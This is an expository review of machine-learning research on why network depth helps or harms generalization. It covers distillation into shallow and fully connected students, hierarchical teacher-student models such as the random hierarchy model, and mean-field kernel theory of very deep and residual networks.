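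So a network without convolution can reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks improve mainly because they were trained on far more photographs, which suggests that giving up local connections hurts mainly by increasing estimation error. On ImageNet, which has finer distinctions between classes, the same network reached only 43.3%, or 51.5% with averaging, while the 18-layer ResNet reached 69.7%. Bachmann and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels for their own networks but not for the ResNet, which probably explains part of the gap.

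These networks aren't shallow, however. The best one has 12 blocks of two layers each, plus a layer at either end, for a depth of 26. A 6-block version was less accurate, reaching 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.7% on ImageNet. The fully connected network that Subramaniam and colleagues built from an 18-layer ResNet is also deep, because they replaced every convolutional layer with fully connected ones. Both results help answer whether a network needs convolution, but neither shows that it can do without depth.

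It is a little puzzling how a network without convolution learns anything useful from a convolutional guide. CKA compares tables of similarities between images, and shuffling a layer's units leaves those similarities unchanged, so the tables don't record where in the image a unit sits. The fully connected network therefore learns which images the guide's layers represent similarly, but not which pixels are neighbours. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* takes a different view.

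That 2026 paper concerns students that are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. It argues that such a student can learn a convolutional teacher's preference for local patterns only if the transfer keeps the teacher's spatial grid, and that even then the outcome depends on optimisation. The two studies use different students and different amounts of data, so both findings may hold in their own settings.

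### Twelve layers on ImageNet

Urban and colleagues tested only shallow networks whose layers run in a single sequence. Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues pointed this out in *Non-deep Networks* (2021) and built ParNet, a 12-layer network that processes the image in three parallel streams at different resolutions and merges them near the end. Few layers normally mean a small receptive field, so each block has a side branch with one fully connected layer, which widens the receptive field without adding depth.

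ParNet learned from the ImageNet labels, without a teacher. The largest version reached 78.55% accuracy, compared with 77.53% for a 50-layer ResNet and 79.63% for a 101-layer one trained with the same recipe. With longer training, larger images and averaging over ten crops of each test image, it reached 80.72%. On CIFAR-10, another version reached 96%, well above any of Urban and colleagues' student networks.

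The version of ParNet that matches the 50-layer ResNet is larger and needs more computation. It has 54.9 million weights and uses 26.7 billion operations per image, against 25.6 million and 8.2 billion for the ResNet. This agrees with Neyshabur's view that depth mainly saves memory and computation. ParNet's twelve layers are still two to four times the depth of Urban and colleagues' convolutional students, so it lowers the depth that ImageNet seems to require but doesn't show that one or two convolutional layers would be enough.

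### Students with more layers than they need

All of this concerns networks with too few layers. Imitation could also help to explain the harm from too many, but there is much less evidence for that. Urban and colleagues' convolutional students had at most four convolutional layers, and accuracy was still rising or level at that depth.

Urban and colleagues' fully connected students got worse beyond two or three hidden layers, even with a teacher. But the number of weights was held fixed as layers were added, so the deeper students had narrower layers, and the decline doesn't show a U-shape at fixed width. The paper doesn't report how closely the deeper students matched the teacher on the training images, so it isn't clear whether they overfitted or trained badly. Bad training is a plausible explanation, because Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks, which have residual connections,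 improved from 6 blocks to 12.

The nearest test with convolutional networks is Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, whose students are deeper and thinner than their teacher. The teacher has five layers. A thin network of up to 19 layers was very hard to train at the time, so Romero and colleagues gave the student a hint from the middle of the teacher. In a first stage, the lower part of the student learns to predict the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, by minimising

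$$\tfrac12\,\|u(x)-r(v(x))\|^2$$

Here $u(x)$ is the output of the teacher's layer, $v(x)$ is the output of the student's chosen layer, and $r$ is a small extra layer that converts the student's output to the size of the teacher's. In the second stage, the whole student learns from both the labels and the teacher's softened probabilities. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Multiplications per image (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
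|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 9 | 725 | 90.18 |
| FitNet 1 | 11 | 0.25 | 30 | 89.01 |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 0.86 | 108 | 91.06 |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 1.6 | 392 | 91.10 |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | 2.5 | 382 | 91.61 |

The 19-layer student did better than its teacher with fewer than a third of the weights. Romero and colleagues also compared depths at a fixed amount of computation. With about 107 million multiplications, an 11-layer student was 4.11 points more accurate than a 5-layer one. With 30 million, ordinary training failed beyond 5 layers and distillation without hints failed beyond 7, but distillation with hints successfully trained a 13-layer student.

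The hints only change where the second stage of training starts, so those failures came from optimisation error, not a lack of capacity. We can learn little about excess depth from these results, though, because the deeper students were also narrower, and 19 layers is well short of the depths at which He and colleagues or Nichani and colleagues saw test risk rise.

A more direct test would keep the width fixed, train ResNets of 18 to 100 layers on the outputs of one good teacher, and check whether test risk still rises with depth. All the students could represent a good function, and the teacher's outputs on altered images would provide more information than the labels about which function to learn. If the rise disappeared, that would suggest that it comes from too little information to pick a good fit, and that extra depth doesn't make good fits unreachable.

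Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) found a hint of this in *Training the Untrainable*. They trained a fully connected network of 50 blocks on ImageNet, and it overfitted almost at once. They then added a penalty, again using CKA, that pushed its layers towards those of an 18-layer ResNet. When the ResNet had random weights, the fully connected network no longer overfitted, and its top-five accuracy rose from 1.65% to 13.10%. The protection against overfitting lasted even when they removed the penalty after 150 training steps, so they think better starting weights probably exist.

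That is still very poor accuracy. A fully connected network of three wide blocks reached 34.09% without a guide, so the guide removed the overfitting without making the extra depth useful. The results were different for a 50-layer convolutional network without residual connections. Guidance from a trained 50-layer ResNet raised that network's top-five accuracy from 70.02% to 78.91%, but guidance from an untrained one didn't help. The network had been underfitting, so the improvement is more relevant to He and colleagues' plain networks than to the rise in test risk among networks that already fit their training data.

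## How much data do shallow and deep networks need to learn a hierarchical teacher?

In distillation, the teacher learned its function from photographs, so nobody can write that function down or say how many layers it needs. In a solvable teacher-student model, theorists choose the teacher's function, so they can calculate how a student's test risk falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows and determine whether the student needs depth.

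The plot of test risk against $n$ is a learning curve. It often follows a power law,

$$\epsilon(n) \sim n^{-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the learning-curve exponent. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples. For a generic function of $d$ inputs, $\beta$ is only about $1/d$, because the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. This is the curse of dimensionality. With 10 inputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many examples, and with 100 inputs about $10^{30}$ times as many.

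Image classifiers do far better than this. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) cites exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for leading networks on ImageNet, so halving the error takes four to ten times as many images. The functions people want to learn must therefore have some structure that networks can exploit.

### Targets made of local pieces

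Favero and colleagues started with a target that is a sum of functions, each of which depends on one patch $x_i$ of $t$ neighbouring inputs:

$$f^*(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

The teacher applies either a separate function to each patch, as in a locally connected network, or the same function to every patch, as in a convolutional network. These functions are random, and $\alpha_t$ sets their smoothness. The student is a kernel predictor that fits its training data exactly. Its kernel resembles the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and filters of size $s$.

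A kernel breaks the target into components and learns them in a fixed order. To a good approximation, $n$ examples are enough for the first $n$ components, and the test risk is whatever remains of the target. Here the components are waves over $s$ inputs. About $k^s$ waves have a frequency below $k$, so $n$ examples cover frequencies up to $n^{1/s}$. The part of the target above frequency $k$ has a size of about $k^{-\alpha_t}$, which gives

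$$\epsilon(n) \sim n^{-\alpha_t/s}$$

The number of inputs $d$ does not appear in the exponent. For rough functions with $\alpha_t = 1$, a student with filters of size 3 needs 8 times as many examples to halve its error, whatever the size of the input. A fully connected student with 9 inputs has $s = 9$ and needs 512 times as many. The formula holds only if the student's filters are at least as large as the target's patches. With smaller filters, the student cannot represent the target, and its error stops falling.

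Weight sharing leaves the learning curve's exponent unchanged, but a student without it needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, rather than weight sharing, defeats the curse of dimensionality. That is right about the exponent, but the constant factor is not small in practice, since a 3×3 filter has 900 positions on a CIFAR-10 image.

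The calculation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, although simulations matched it closely. On CIFAR-10, kernels with smaller filters also had learning curves that fell faster. The main limitation is that the target is a sum of contributions from separate patches, so it doesn't depend on how two patches relate, and a student with one hidden layer is enough to learn it.

### Deep convolutional kernels

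Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, extended the theory to kernels of deep networks whose filters do not overlap. In these networks, units in each layer depend on larger blocks of the input than units in the layer below. They proved that the kernel's components fall into groups, one for each hidden layer, and that the components in a layer's group depend only on blocks of that layer's size. The student can represent functions of the whole input, but at a given high frequency it learns components that depend on small blocks first.

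Suppose the target depends on blocks with $D_{\text{target}}$ free variables, while the student's top units depend on $D_{\text{student}}$. (Every patch has length 1, so a patch of three inputs has two free variables.) The predicted exponent is

$$\beta = \frac{2m}{2\nu + D_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{2\nu + D_{\text{student}}}{D_{\text{student}}}$$

where $m$ measures the smoothness of the target and $\nu$ is ½ for the NTK. As the input grows, the last factor approaches 1 and $\beta$ settles at a positive value that depends on the size of the target's blocks. The deep student therefore adapts to the spatial scale of the target, and nobody has to choose the right filter size in advance. In simulations, a student of depth 4 avoided the curse of dimensionality on targets that came from kernels of depth 2 and 3. It failed to avoid it on a target of depth 4, which depends on the whole input at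 once.

Depth has this effect only when combined with local connections. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in fully connected networks, the kernel's high-frequency components are ranked the same way at every depth.

They then used a deep convolutional network with random weights and infinite width as the teacher. They proved that no method, including a student with the same architecture, can make the error fall faster than $n^{-3/D}$, where $D$ is the number of free variables in the whole input. With 1,024 inputs in patches of two, $D$ is 512, and halving the error would take about $10^{51}$ times as many examples. The bound holds because the output of an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian random function. The best possible predictor for such a function is kernel regression with the function's own covariance, so no other method can have a better learning curve.

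A hierarchical structure thus doesn't make a function easy to learn. An infinitely wide teacher passes an unlimited number of channels from each layer to the next, whereas each node in the compositional functions of Poggio and colleagues passes on a single number. Cagnetta and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that kernels can't learn even those simpler functions efficiently.

### Interactions between distant patches

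Xiao (2022), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, compared kernels of different depths on targets that combine two patches. Xiao let the number of inputs $d$ grow and asked which components a kernel learns from about $d^r$ examples. The answer is those whose "learning index" is below $r$. The index is the sum of two costs:

- The frequency cost is the degree $h$ of the interaction, which is the number of factors multiplied together, times $\alpha$, where each patch has $d^\alpha$ inputs.
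- The spatial cost is the length of the shortest set of connections that joins both patches to the network's output. A connection into a filter that covers $d^a$ positions has length $a$.

For a fully connected network of any depth, the index is $h$. The table shows what four architectures can learn from $d^{2.8}$ examples. Two patches are "near" if the same second-layer filter covers both, and "far" if their paths through the network meet only at the top.

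| Convolutional layers | Patch size | Later filters | Highest degree, near patches | Highest degree, far patches | Examples for degree 17, near patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully connected) | – | – | 2 | 2 | $d^{17}$ |
| 1 | $d^{0.5}$ | – | 3 | 3 | $d^{9.5}$ |
| 3 | $d^{0.5}$ | $d^{0.25}$ | 4 | 3 | $d^{9.25}$ |
| 10 | $d^{0.1}$ | $d^{0.1}$ | 17 | 9 | $d^{2.7}$ |

With 1,024 inputs, $d^{0.1}$ is 2, so the ten-layer network is a binary tree that combines two values at each node.

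This proves that deeper convolutional kernels can have lower test risk when they fit their training data exactly. But the deeper networks in the comparison also have smaller filters. In the table, most of the improvement comes from shrinking the first patches from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{0.1}$, so that learning high-degree interactions within a patch takes much less data. Adding layers allows the filters to shrink while the network still covers the whole input. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a product of spheres, which is not true of photographs.

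### The random hierarchy model

Fixed kernels seem to be limited on hierarchical targets because they can't learn new features. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies finite networks trained in a regime where features do change. Its task, the random hierarchy model, generates each input from a class label. The label can be represented by any of $m$ equivalent groups of $s$ high-level features, called synonyms, and the generator picks one. It then replaces each feature in the group with $s$ lower-level features in the same way. After $L$ levels this produces an input of $d = s^L$ symbols. The rules are random but fixed for a given task, and no group stands for two different features, so every input has only one possible label.

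The generator makes one choice at each node of the tree, and the tree has $(d-1)/(s-1)$ nodes. The number of distinct inputs in each class is therefore

$$m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks of depth $L+1$, with filters that fit the tree exactly. They counted a task as learned when the test error dropped below a tenth of the error from guessing. With $n_c$ classes, the number of examples this took was close to

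$$n^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

Deep fully connected networks needed about $s^L$ times as many examples, where $s^L$ is the number of inputs. The table applies these formulas to a tree with two branches and four choices at each node. The formulas describe the trend for large $m$, so the last two columns are rough estimates at $m=4$.

| Levels | Inputs | Nodes | Distinct inputs per class | Examples per class, convolutional | Examples per class, deep fully connected |
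|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | $4^7$ = 16,384 | 64 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | $4^{15}$ ≈ 1.07 billion | 256 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | $4^{31}$ ≈ $4.6\times10^{18}$ | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Each extra level doubles the input size $d$. It also squares the number of distinct inputs and multiplies the result by four, but the convolutional network needs only four times as many examples. In this case the network needs $d^2$ examples per class, a polynomial in $d$.

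Fully connected networks with one hidden layer did much worse, needing a number of examples proportional to the number of distinct inputs just to reduce their error to 70% of that from guessing. If they needed a tenth of the inputs, the table's task would take about 1,600 examples per class with three levels and 107 million with four. But Cagnetta and colleagues measured this only on trees with two levels and did not prove it for taller ones.

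These shallow networks were wide enough to fit their training data, and making them wider did not help, so their errors on new inputs are mostly estimation error. Depth here reduces the number of examples needed to find a function, whereas in the expressivity theorems it reduces the size of the network needed to represent one.

### How a deep network finds the hierarchy

The deep networks succeeded by learning to treat synonyms alike. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped groups of input symbols for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed. Once the training set was large enough for the network to learn the task, swaps at the lowest level hardly changed the output of any layer from the second onwards, and later layers were also insensitive to swaps at higher levels. If a network can replace each group with the feature it stands for, it can reduce an input of 8 symbols to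 4, then 2, then the label.

To find the synonyms, a learner can count how often each group appears in each class. Because the rules are random, a given pair of symbols in a given position is more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms share the same class frequencies. The required number of examples follows from comparing this signal with the noise in the counts. With $v$ possible symbols at each level there are $mv$ meaningful groups. The relative sizes are

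$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{n}{n_c\,mv}\right)^{-1/2}$$

and they are equal when $n = n_c m^L$. Take the three-level tree with four symbols. A class label leads to a given position by $4^3 = 64$ sequences of choices, which are spread over 16 pairs of symbols, or 4 sequences per pair on average. Random fluctuations in that number are about half its size. The counts are equally uncertain when each pair appears about 4 times per class in the training data, which takes 64 examples per class.

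For a small network that reads a single patch, Cagnetta and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent can pick up this signal. For deep networks trained in the ordinary way, the evidence is experimental. They also ran two experiments to find out what the networks depend on:

- When they used the NTK of the matching convolutional network, so that features could not change, the error stayed well above zero even with nearly all possible inputs in the training set.
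- When they chose the rules so that every group was equally common in all classes, matching networks whose features could change stayed close to guessing in most cases, even with more than 90% of all inputs.

The rules in the latter experiment generalise parity, so the failure fits Malach and colleagues' theorem that gradient descent makes no progress on a target uncorrelated with anything simpler. The theorem also helps to explain Ren and colleagues' proof of depth separation, because the small blocks in their target give the early layers something to learn before the large blocks matter. Their proof covers hierarchies with more levels than Cagnetta and colleagues' shallow-network experiments do, but it does not cover ordinary training.

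There is some evidence that photographs have this hierarchical structure. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, should take about 1,000 to 30,000 images if the hierarchy has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. Modern networks need a comparable number. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed numbers, and with four levels and 15 synonyms it would be about 500,000, ten times the size of the training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) offers more direct evidence. It develops a theory of how diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, assemble hierarchical data. The theory predicts an abrupt transition during generation, and experiments on images and text confirmed it.

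### Features that can move

In the random hierarchy model, every feature has a fixed position, but in an image a cat's ear can shift by a few pixels without changing the label. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, therefore placed each informative feature, at every level, at random among $s_0+1$ positions and left the other $s_0$ empty. The input grows to $d = (s(s_0+1))^L$ symbols, of which only $s^L$ carry information.

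For networks that match the structure of the data, they measured

$$n^*_{\text{conv}} \approx C_1\,(s_0+1)^2\, n_c m^L, \qquad n^*_{\text{local}} \approx C_0\,(s_0+1)^L\, n_c m^L$$

where the locally connected network has no weight sharing, $C_1$ is a constant, and $C_0$ seems to grow as $s^{L/2}$. A simple count makes the factor $(s_0+1)^L$ plausible. Any one position holds an informative symbol in only one out of $(s_0+1)^L$ examples, and a unit without shared weights sees only its own positions. With one empty place per feature and four levels, this factor is 16, compared with 4 for the convolutional network. At ten levels it is 1,024, compared with 4.

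The saving from weight sharing therefore grows with the number of levels. But in the original random hierarchy, a calculation for a single step of gradient descent showed no saving, because averaging over positions weakens the signal as much as the noise.

For a fixed input size $d$, the task is easier when more of the input is empty. With two branches and four synonyms, the locally connected network needs a number of examples proportional to $F^{1.5}d^{2.5}$, where $F$ is the fraction of informative symbols. Halving $F$ cuts the number of examples needed by almost two thirds, because the input then has fewer informative symbols and fewer levels.

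The model also reproduces a correlation seen on CIFAR-10, where architectures whose outputs change less when an image is slightly deformed have lower test error. In the sparse hierarchy, networks learned to ignore small shifts and synonyms at the same training set size, which would explain the correlation.

### Students with more layers than their teacher

Too few layers clearly hurt in these models, but most of the papers were not designed to test whether too many do. Favero and colleagues used teachers and students that correspond to one hidden layer, so they trained no student deeper than its teacher. Xiao assumes that the number of layers stays bounded as the input grows, and compares deep convolutional networks only with shallower ones that have larger filters. Xiao's theorem also covers fully connected layers added on top of a network that already spans its input. It predicts that for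 large inputs these layers neither help nor harm, because they leave the learning index unchanged.

In their kernel study, Cagnetta and colleagues predict a modest penalty for students deeper than the teacher. When the teacher has one hidden layer and patches of three inputs, and both teacher and student use the NTK, their formula gives $\beta = 1/2$ for a student of matching depth, which therefore needs four times as many examples to halve its error. A deeper student that spans a very large input has $\beta$ close to $1/3$ and needs about eight times as many. With enough data, the deeper student must therefore have the higher test risk, although it still avoids the curse of dimensionality. In their simulations, students of depth 3 did about as well as students of depth 2 on targets of depth 2.

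This is roughly a U-shape, since a student with too few layers can't represent the target and one with too many learns it more slowly. But the exponent depends on the student only through the size of its largest receptive field, so once that field covers the whole input, adding layers doesn't change the exponent and the formula predicts a plateau. Non-overlapping filters also limit the student's depth. If each filter covers at least two positions, a network on 1,024 inputs can have at most ten such layers. Nichani and colleagues saw test loss rise in CNTKs with overlapping filters, which put no such limit on depth.

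For networks that learn features, the formula $n_c m^L$ depends on the height of the data's hierarchy, not the depth of the network, so it predicts no harm from extra layers. In their one relevant experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues trained 6-layer fully connected networks on shorter hierarchies and found roughly the same test error as with networks whose depth equalled the number of levels. Their convolutional networks always had depth $L+1$. In the sparse version, the networks used for the two formulas had depths matched to the hierarchy. Tomasini and Wyart also studied standard architectures such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, which usually have many more layers than a hierarchy of two or three levels, but these differ in much more than depth.

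The result for 6 layers is weak evidence about networks with 100 layers. The random hierarchy experiments also used layers so wide that extra width no longer improved accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues found that test risk is much less prone to rise with depth in wide ResNets than in narrow ones. A better test would train convolutional networks of 4 to 100 layers on random hierarchies at a modest fixed width. The experimenter would know exactly how many layers the target needs, which isn't known for CIFAR-10, and could see whether test risk starts to rise just beyond that depth, far beyond it, or not at all.

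## Why can a very deep, very wide network fit its training data and fail on new data?

The accounts of depth so far mostly predict that test risk levels off once a network has enough layers. But a theory of very wide networks with random initial weights predicts that, beyond a certain depth, some of these networks fit their training images easily but give answers on new images that hardly depend on the labels they learned. According to the theory, this happens because of how passing through many layers changes the similarity between two inputs.

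### Similarity from layer to layer

In a very wide layer with random weights, the network's view of two images comes down to a single number, their correlation $c_l$ at layer $l$. It is 1 if the layer responds identically to both images and 0 if its responses are unrelated. Each layer turns the old correlation into a new one by a fixed rule. For ReLU units, with weights scaled so that signals keep their size, the rule is

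$$c_{l+1} = \frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-c_l^2} + c_l\,(\pi-\arccos c_l)\Big)$$

If two images start with a correlation of 0, their correlation rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. A pair that starts at 0.6 reaches 0.91 after ten layers, so the difference between the two pairs shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.04. With more layers, the correlation converges to 1 for any pair of images, so the network gradually loses the information about which images were alike.

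With S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, the limit depends on the spread of the initial weights. Let $\chi_1$ be the factor by which one layer multiplies a tiny difference between two inputs.

- If $\chi_1<1$, differences die out and every pair converges to a correlation of 1. Theorists call this the ordered phase.
- If $\chi_1>1$, nearly identical inputs drift apart until every pair has the same correlation $c^*<1$. This is the chaotic phase. Near $c^*$, each layer multiplies the remaining deviation by another factor, $\chi_*<1$.
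- If $\chi_1=1$, the network is on the critical line between the phases. Correlations still converge to 1, but slowly, as a power of depth.

### Trainability and generalization

These results describe a network before training. Xiao and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, connected them to training through the NTK, which also builds up layer by layer:

$$K_{l+1}(x,x') = C_{l+1}(x,x') + s_l(x,x')\,K_l(x,x')$$

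Here $C_{l+1}$ is the covariance of the two inputs' signals, and $s_l$ is the variance of the weights times the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs. $s_l$ equals $\chi_1$ when an input is paired with itself, and tends to $\chi_*$ for two different inputs in the chaotic phase.

Trainability depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training images. Gradient descent learns each component of the labels at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and the fraction still unlearned after time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ at step size $\eta$. The step size cannot much exceed $2/\lambda_{\max}$ without training diverging, so the slowest component takes on the order of $\kappa$ steps, and a network with a huge $\kappa$ is untrainable in practice.

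Generalization can be studied through the mean predictor, $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$, which gives the weight of each training label in the prediction for a new input $x$. If depth has made $x$ equally similar to every training image, these weights no longer depend on $x$. If the labels also average to zero, the prediction is zero for every new image. The table shows what happens as the number of layers $l$ grows, for $m$ training inputs.

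| | Ordered, $\chi_1<1$ | Critical, $\chi_1=1$ | Chaotic, $\chi_1>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel between training inputs | all entries become equal | entries grow in proportion to $l$; different inputs have a third of the value of identical ones | a growing multiple of the identity matrix |
| Condition number | grows at least like $\chi_1^{-l}/l$ | tends to $(m+2)/2$ | tends to 1 |
| Prediction on new inputs | tends to a limit that depends on the input | shrinks like $1/l$ | shrinks like $l(\chi_*/\chi_1)^l$ |

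Suppose that $\chi_1=1.2$ and $\chi_*=0.8$. After 50 layers, the kernel between an image and itself is about 45,000 times the signal variance, while the kernel between two different images is at most 5 times the signal variance. A training step that changes the network's output on one image by 1 therefore changes its output on any other image by about 0.0001 or less. This makes training easy, because fitting one image's label barely changes the outputs on the others. It also means that the network's output on new images stays close to its value at random initialization. The factor $l(\chi_*/\chi_1)^l$ is 0.006 at 20 layers and less than a ten-millionth at 50.

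In the ordered phase, all images look almost the same to the network, so it quickly learns the average label but takes very long to learn how the labels differ. With $\chi_1=0.8$, the factor $\chi_1^{-l}/l$ is about 1,400 at 50 layers and 49 million at 100. The tiny differences that remain still reflect the images, and $K(X,X)^{-1}$ magnifies them by as much as depth has shrunk them, so a network that could finish training would still generalize. Adding a dropout layer, which randomly switches off units, just before the output keeps the condition number finite.

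Xiao and colleagues illustrate the two phases with the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/h}$. When the bandwidth $h$ is very large, every pair of inputs has a similarity near 1, as in the ordered phase. When $h$ is very small, any two different inputs have a similarity near 0, as in the chaotic phase.

On the critical line, the condition number is 501 for 1,000 training images at any depth, and predictions shrink only like $1/l$ with depth $l$. This shrinking can raise squared loss before it lowers accuracy.

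### Flattening and average pooling

A convolutional network's kernel measures the similarity between every position in one image and every position in another. At the start of training, the weights at all nine positions in a 3×3 filter normally have the same variance, so each layer blurs these similarities by averaging them over neighbouring positions. With circular padding, repeated blurring eventually removes everything except the uniform part. A pattern in the similarities that repeats every 8 pixels keeps about 80% of its strength per layer and about 11% after ten layers, while one that repeats every 32 pixels keeps about 28% after 100 layers.

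The final layers determine which of these comparisons the network uses. Flattening uses only those between matching positions. After enough blurring, these comparisons are the same as in a fully connected network, so the two kernels become almost identical and the network loses the advantage of convolution.

Average pooling compares all pairs of positions, so even when an image is compared with itself, most of the comparisons are between different positions. Pooling therefore divides the gap between an image's similarity to itself and its similarity to other images by $d$, the number of positions. In the ordered phase and on the critical line, this makes the condition number about $d$ times larger and training correspondingly slower. In the chaotic phase, it makes predictions on new images about $d$ times larger, so pooled networks keep generalizing at depths where flattened ones have stopped.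 But with 1,024 positions and the values of $\chi_1$ and $\chi_*$ above, pooling delays the decay of these predictions by only about 17 layers.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test these predictions on finite networks, Xiao and colleagues trained flattened convolutional networks with 400 combinations of depth and initial weight variance on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network classified all of its training images correctly but only about 10% of the test images, no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth grew, while generalization improved. As predicted, the depth limit was proportional to $-1/\log\chi_1$ for training in the ordered phase and to $-1/\log(\chi_*/\chi_1)$ for generalization in the chaotic phase.

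They also computed the infinite-width predictions directly, with and without pooling. As predicted, flattening beat pooling by a wide margin in a strip of the ordered phase, although practitioners usually expect pooling to do better. Further tests with 8,000 training images, depths from 1 to 100 and nine settings of the bias variance gave the same depth limits.

These training sets are small, and merely guessing on new images is a more extreme failure than the rise in test risk in ResNets. Still, the experiment shows that increasing depth alone, with the spread of the initial weights fixed, can turn a network that generalizes into one that only memorizes.

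### Convolutional networks with 10,000 layers

The theory also offers a way to avoid the harm. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain convolutional networks, without residual connections or batch normalization, at depths of up to 10,000 layers. They put the initial weights on the critical line and made them orthogonal, so that each layer preserves the length of its input. On MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after about seven epochs, while one with ordinary random weights was still below 60% after about 60.

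One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared networks of 32 to 8,192 layers whose initial weights were spread evenly over each filter. Training accuracy reached 100% in all but the deepest network, which was stopped early. Test accuracy fell as depth grew, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest networks barely beat a fully connected one.

They suspected that blurring made accuracy fall with depth. Their networks first shrink each image to an 8×8 grid, where blurring removes about 20% of even the slowest-fading pattern's strength per layer and more than 99.9% over 32 layers. They therefore set every initial weight to zero except those at the centre of each filter, so that the network starts out treating each position separately, without blurring. With this change, a 10,000-layer network reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST, and accuracy no longer fell with depth. They also compared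 five ways of spreading the weights across the filter, and accuracy fell faster with depth the more evenly the weights were spread.

The two sets of networks in this experiment have the same architecture, so they can represent the same functions and have the same VC dimension. Changing only the starting weights was enough to remove the decline. At least in these networks, the harm must therefore come from which of the many possible fits training reaches, not from capacity alone.

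In 2020, Xiao and colleagues attributed the decline to the flattened kernel converging to the fully connected one. This explanation does not fit the 2018 networks exactly, because they ended in average pooling, which gives a different kernel. The 2018 paper reports that even with centred weights, test performance stopped improving at tens or hundreds of layers.

### Limits of the theory

Nichani and colleagues point out that the theory implies the CNTK's performance must eventually get worse as depth increases, at least with flattening and circular padding, but doesn't say which depth is best. They turned to linear kernels, for which they could calculate the best depth. The theory also doesn't explain why the first added layers help, since its formulas hold only once the correlations are close to their limits.

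It also assumes infinite width and a kernel that stays fixed during training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks often break this assumption, because they are too narrow or use large learning rates. They leave residual networks with batch normalization to future work, and Nichani and colleagues found the clearest U-shape in those networks.

They did analyse ReLU networks with residual connections but without normalization. The kernel's entries grow exponentially with depth and gradients explode, but the condition number still tends to $m/3+1$, as it does without residual connections. Layer normalization, which rescales the signal within each layer, removes the exponential growth but leaves the condition number unchanged. In this theory, residual connections alone don't prevent the kernel from losing its dependence on the inputs.

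### Residual branches that shrink with depth

A small change to the residual block does prevent it. If each of $L$ blocks adds its output at full strength, with weights scaled as in the ReLU example above, the mean square of the signal doubles at every block and grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$ over 50 blocks. The remedy is to divide each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks:

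$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \frac{a}{\sqrt L}\,g_l(x_{l-1})$$

where $g_l$ is the block's function and $a$ is a constant. With $a=1$, the mean square then grows by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$, however many blocks there are. The correlation between inputs also changes by a limited amount. A pair that starts at 0 ends near 0.25, and one that starts at 0.6 ends near 0.67, whether the network has 50 blocks or 5,000.

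*Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) shows that the NTK of a residual network with scaled branches converges to a limit that still depends on the inputs. It also derives a joint limit of infinite width and depth in which the features change during training, though the derivation uses methods from physics and is not a formal proof. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate for convolutional ResNets stayed the same as depth and width grew, but most runs lasted only 10 to 20 epochs. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) likewise finds that, in linear residual networks, activity diverges with depth when the branches are unscaled but has a well-defined limit when they are scaled.

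In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected residual networks of 8 to 1,024 blocks on CIFAR-10. With scaled branches and a matching learning rate, training loss kept improving with depth. Without scaling, it got worse at very large depths, even with the best learning rate for each network. These results are for training loss, so they don't show whether test risk rises with depth.

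*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on test risk. It compares three kinds of network of width 128 on CIFAR-10. Plain networks made little progress as depth grew. Unscaled residual networks eventually overfitted, for instance at 16 layers. Residual networks with scaled branches improved in both training and test loss. The paper also proves that training converges to a limit as depth grows, for blocks with a single layer and under some technical assumptions. It also shows that scaling may not be enough if a ReLU follows the addition, as in the original ResNet block, because the signal can keep growing with depth. This is consistent with the success of pre-activation blocks at 1,001 layers, although those networks also used batch normalization.

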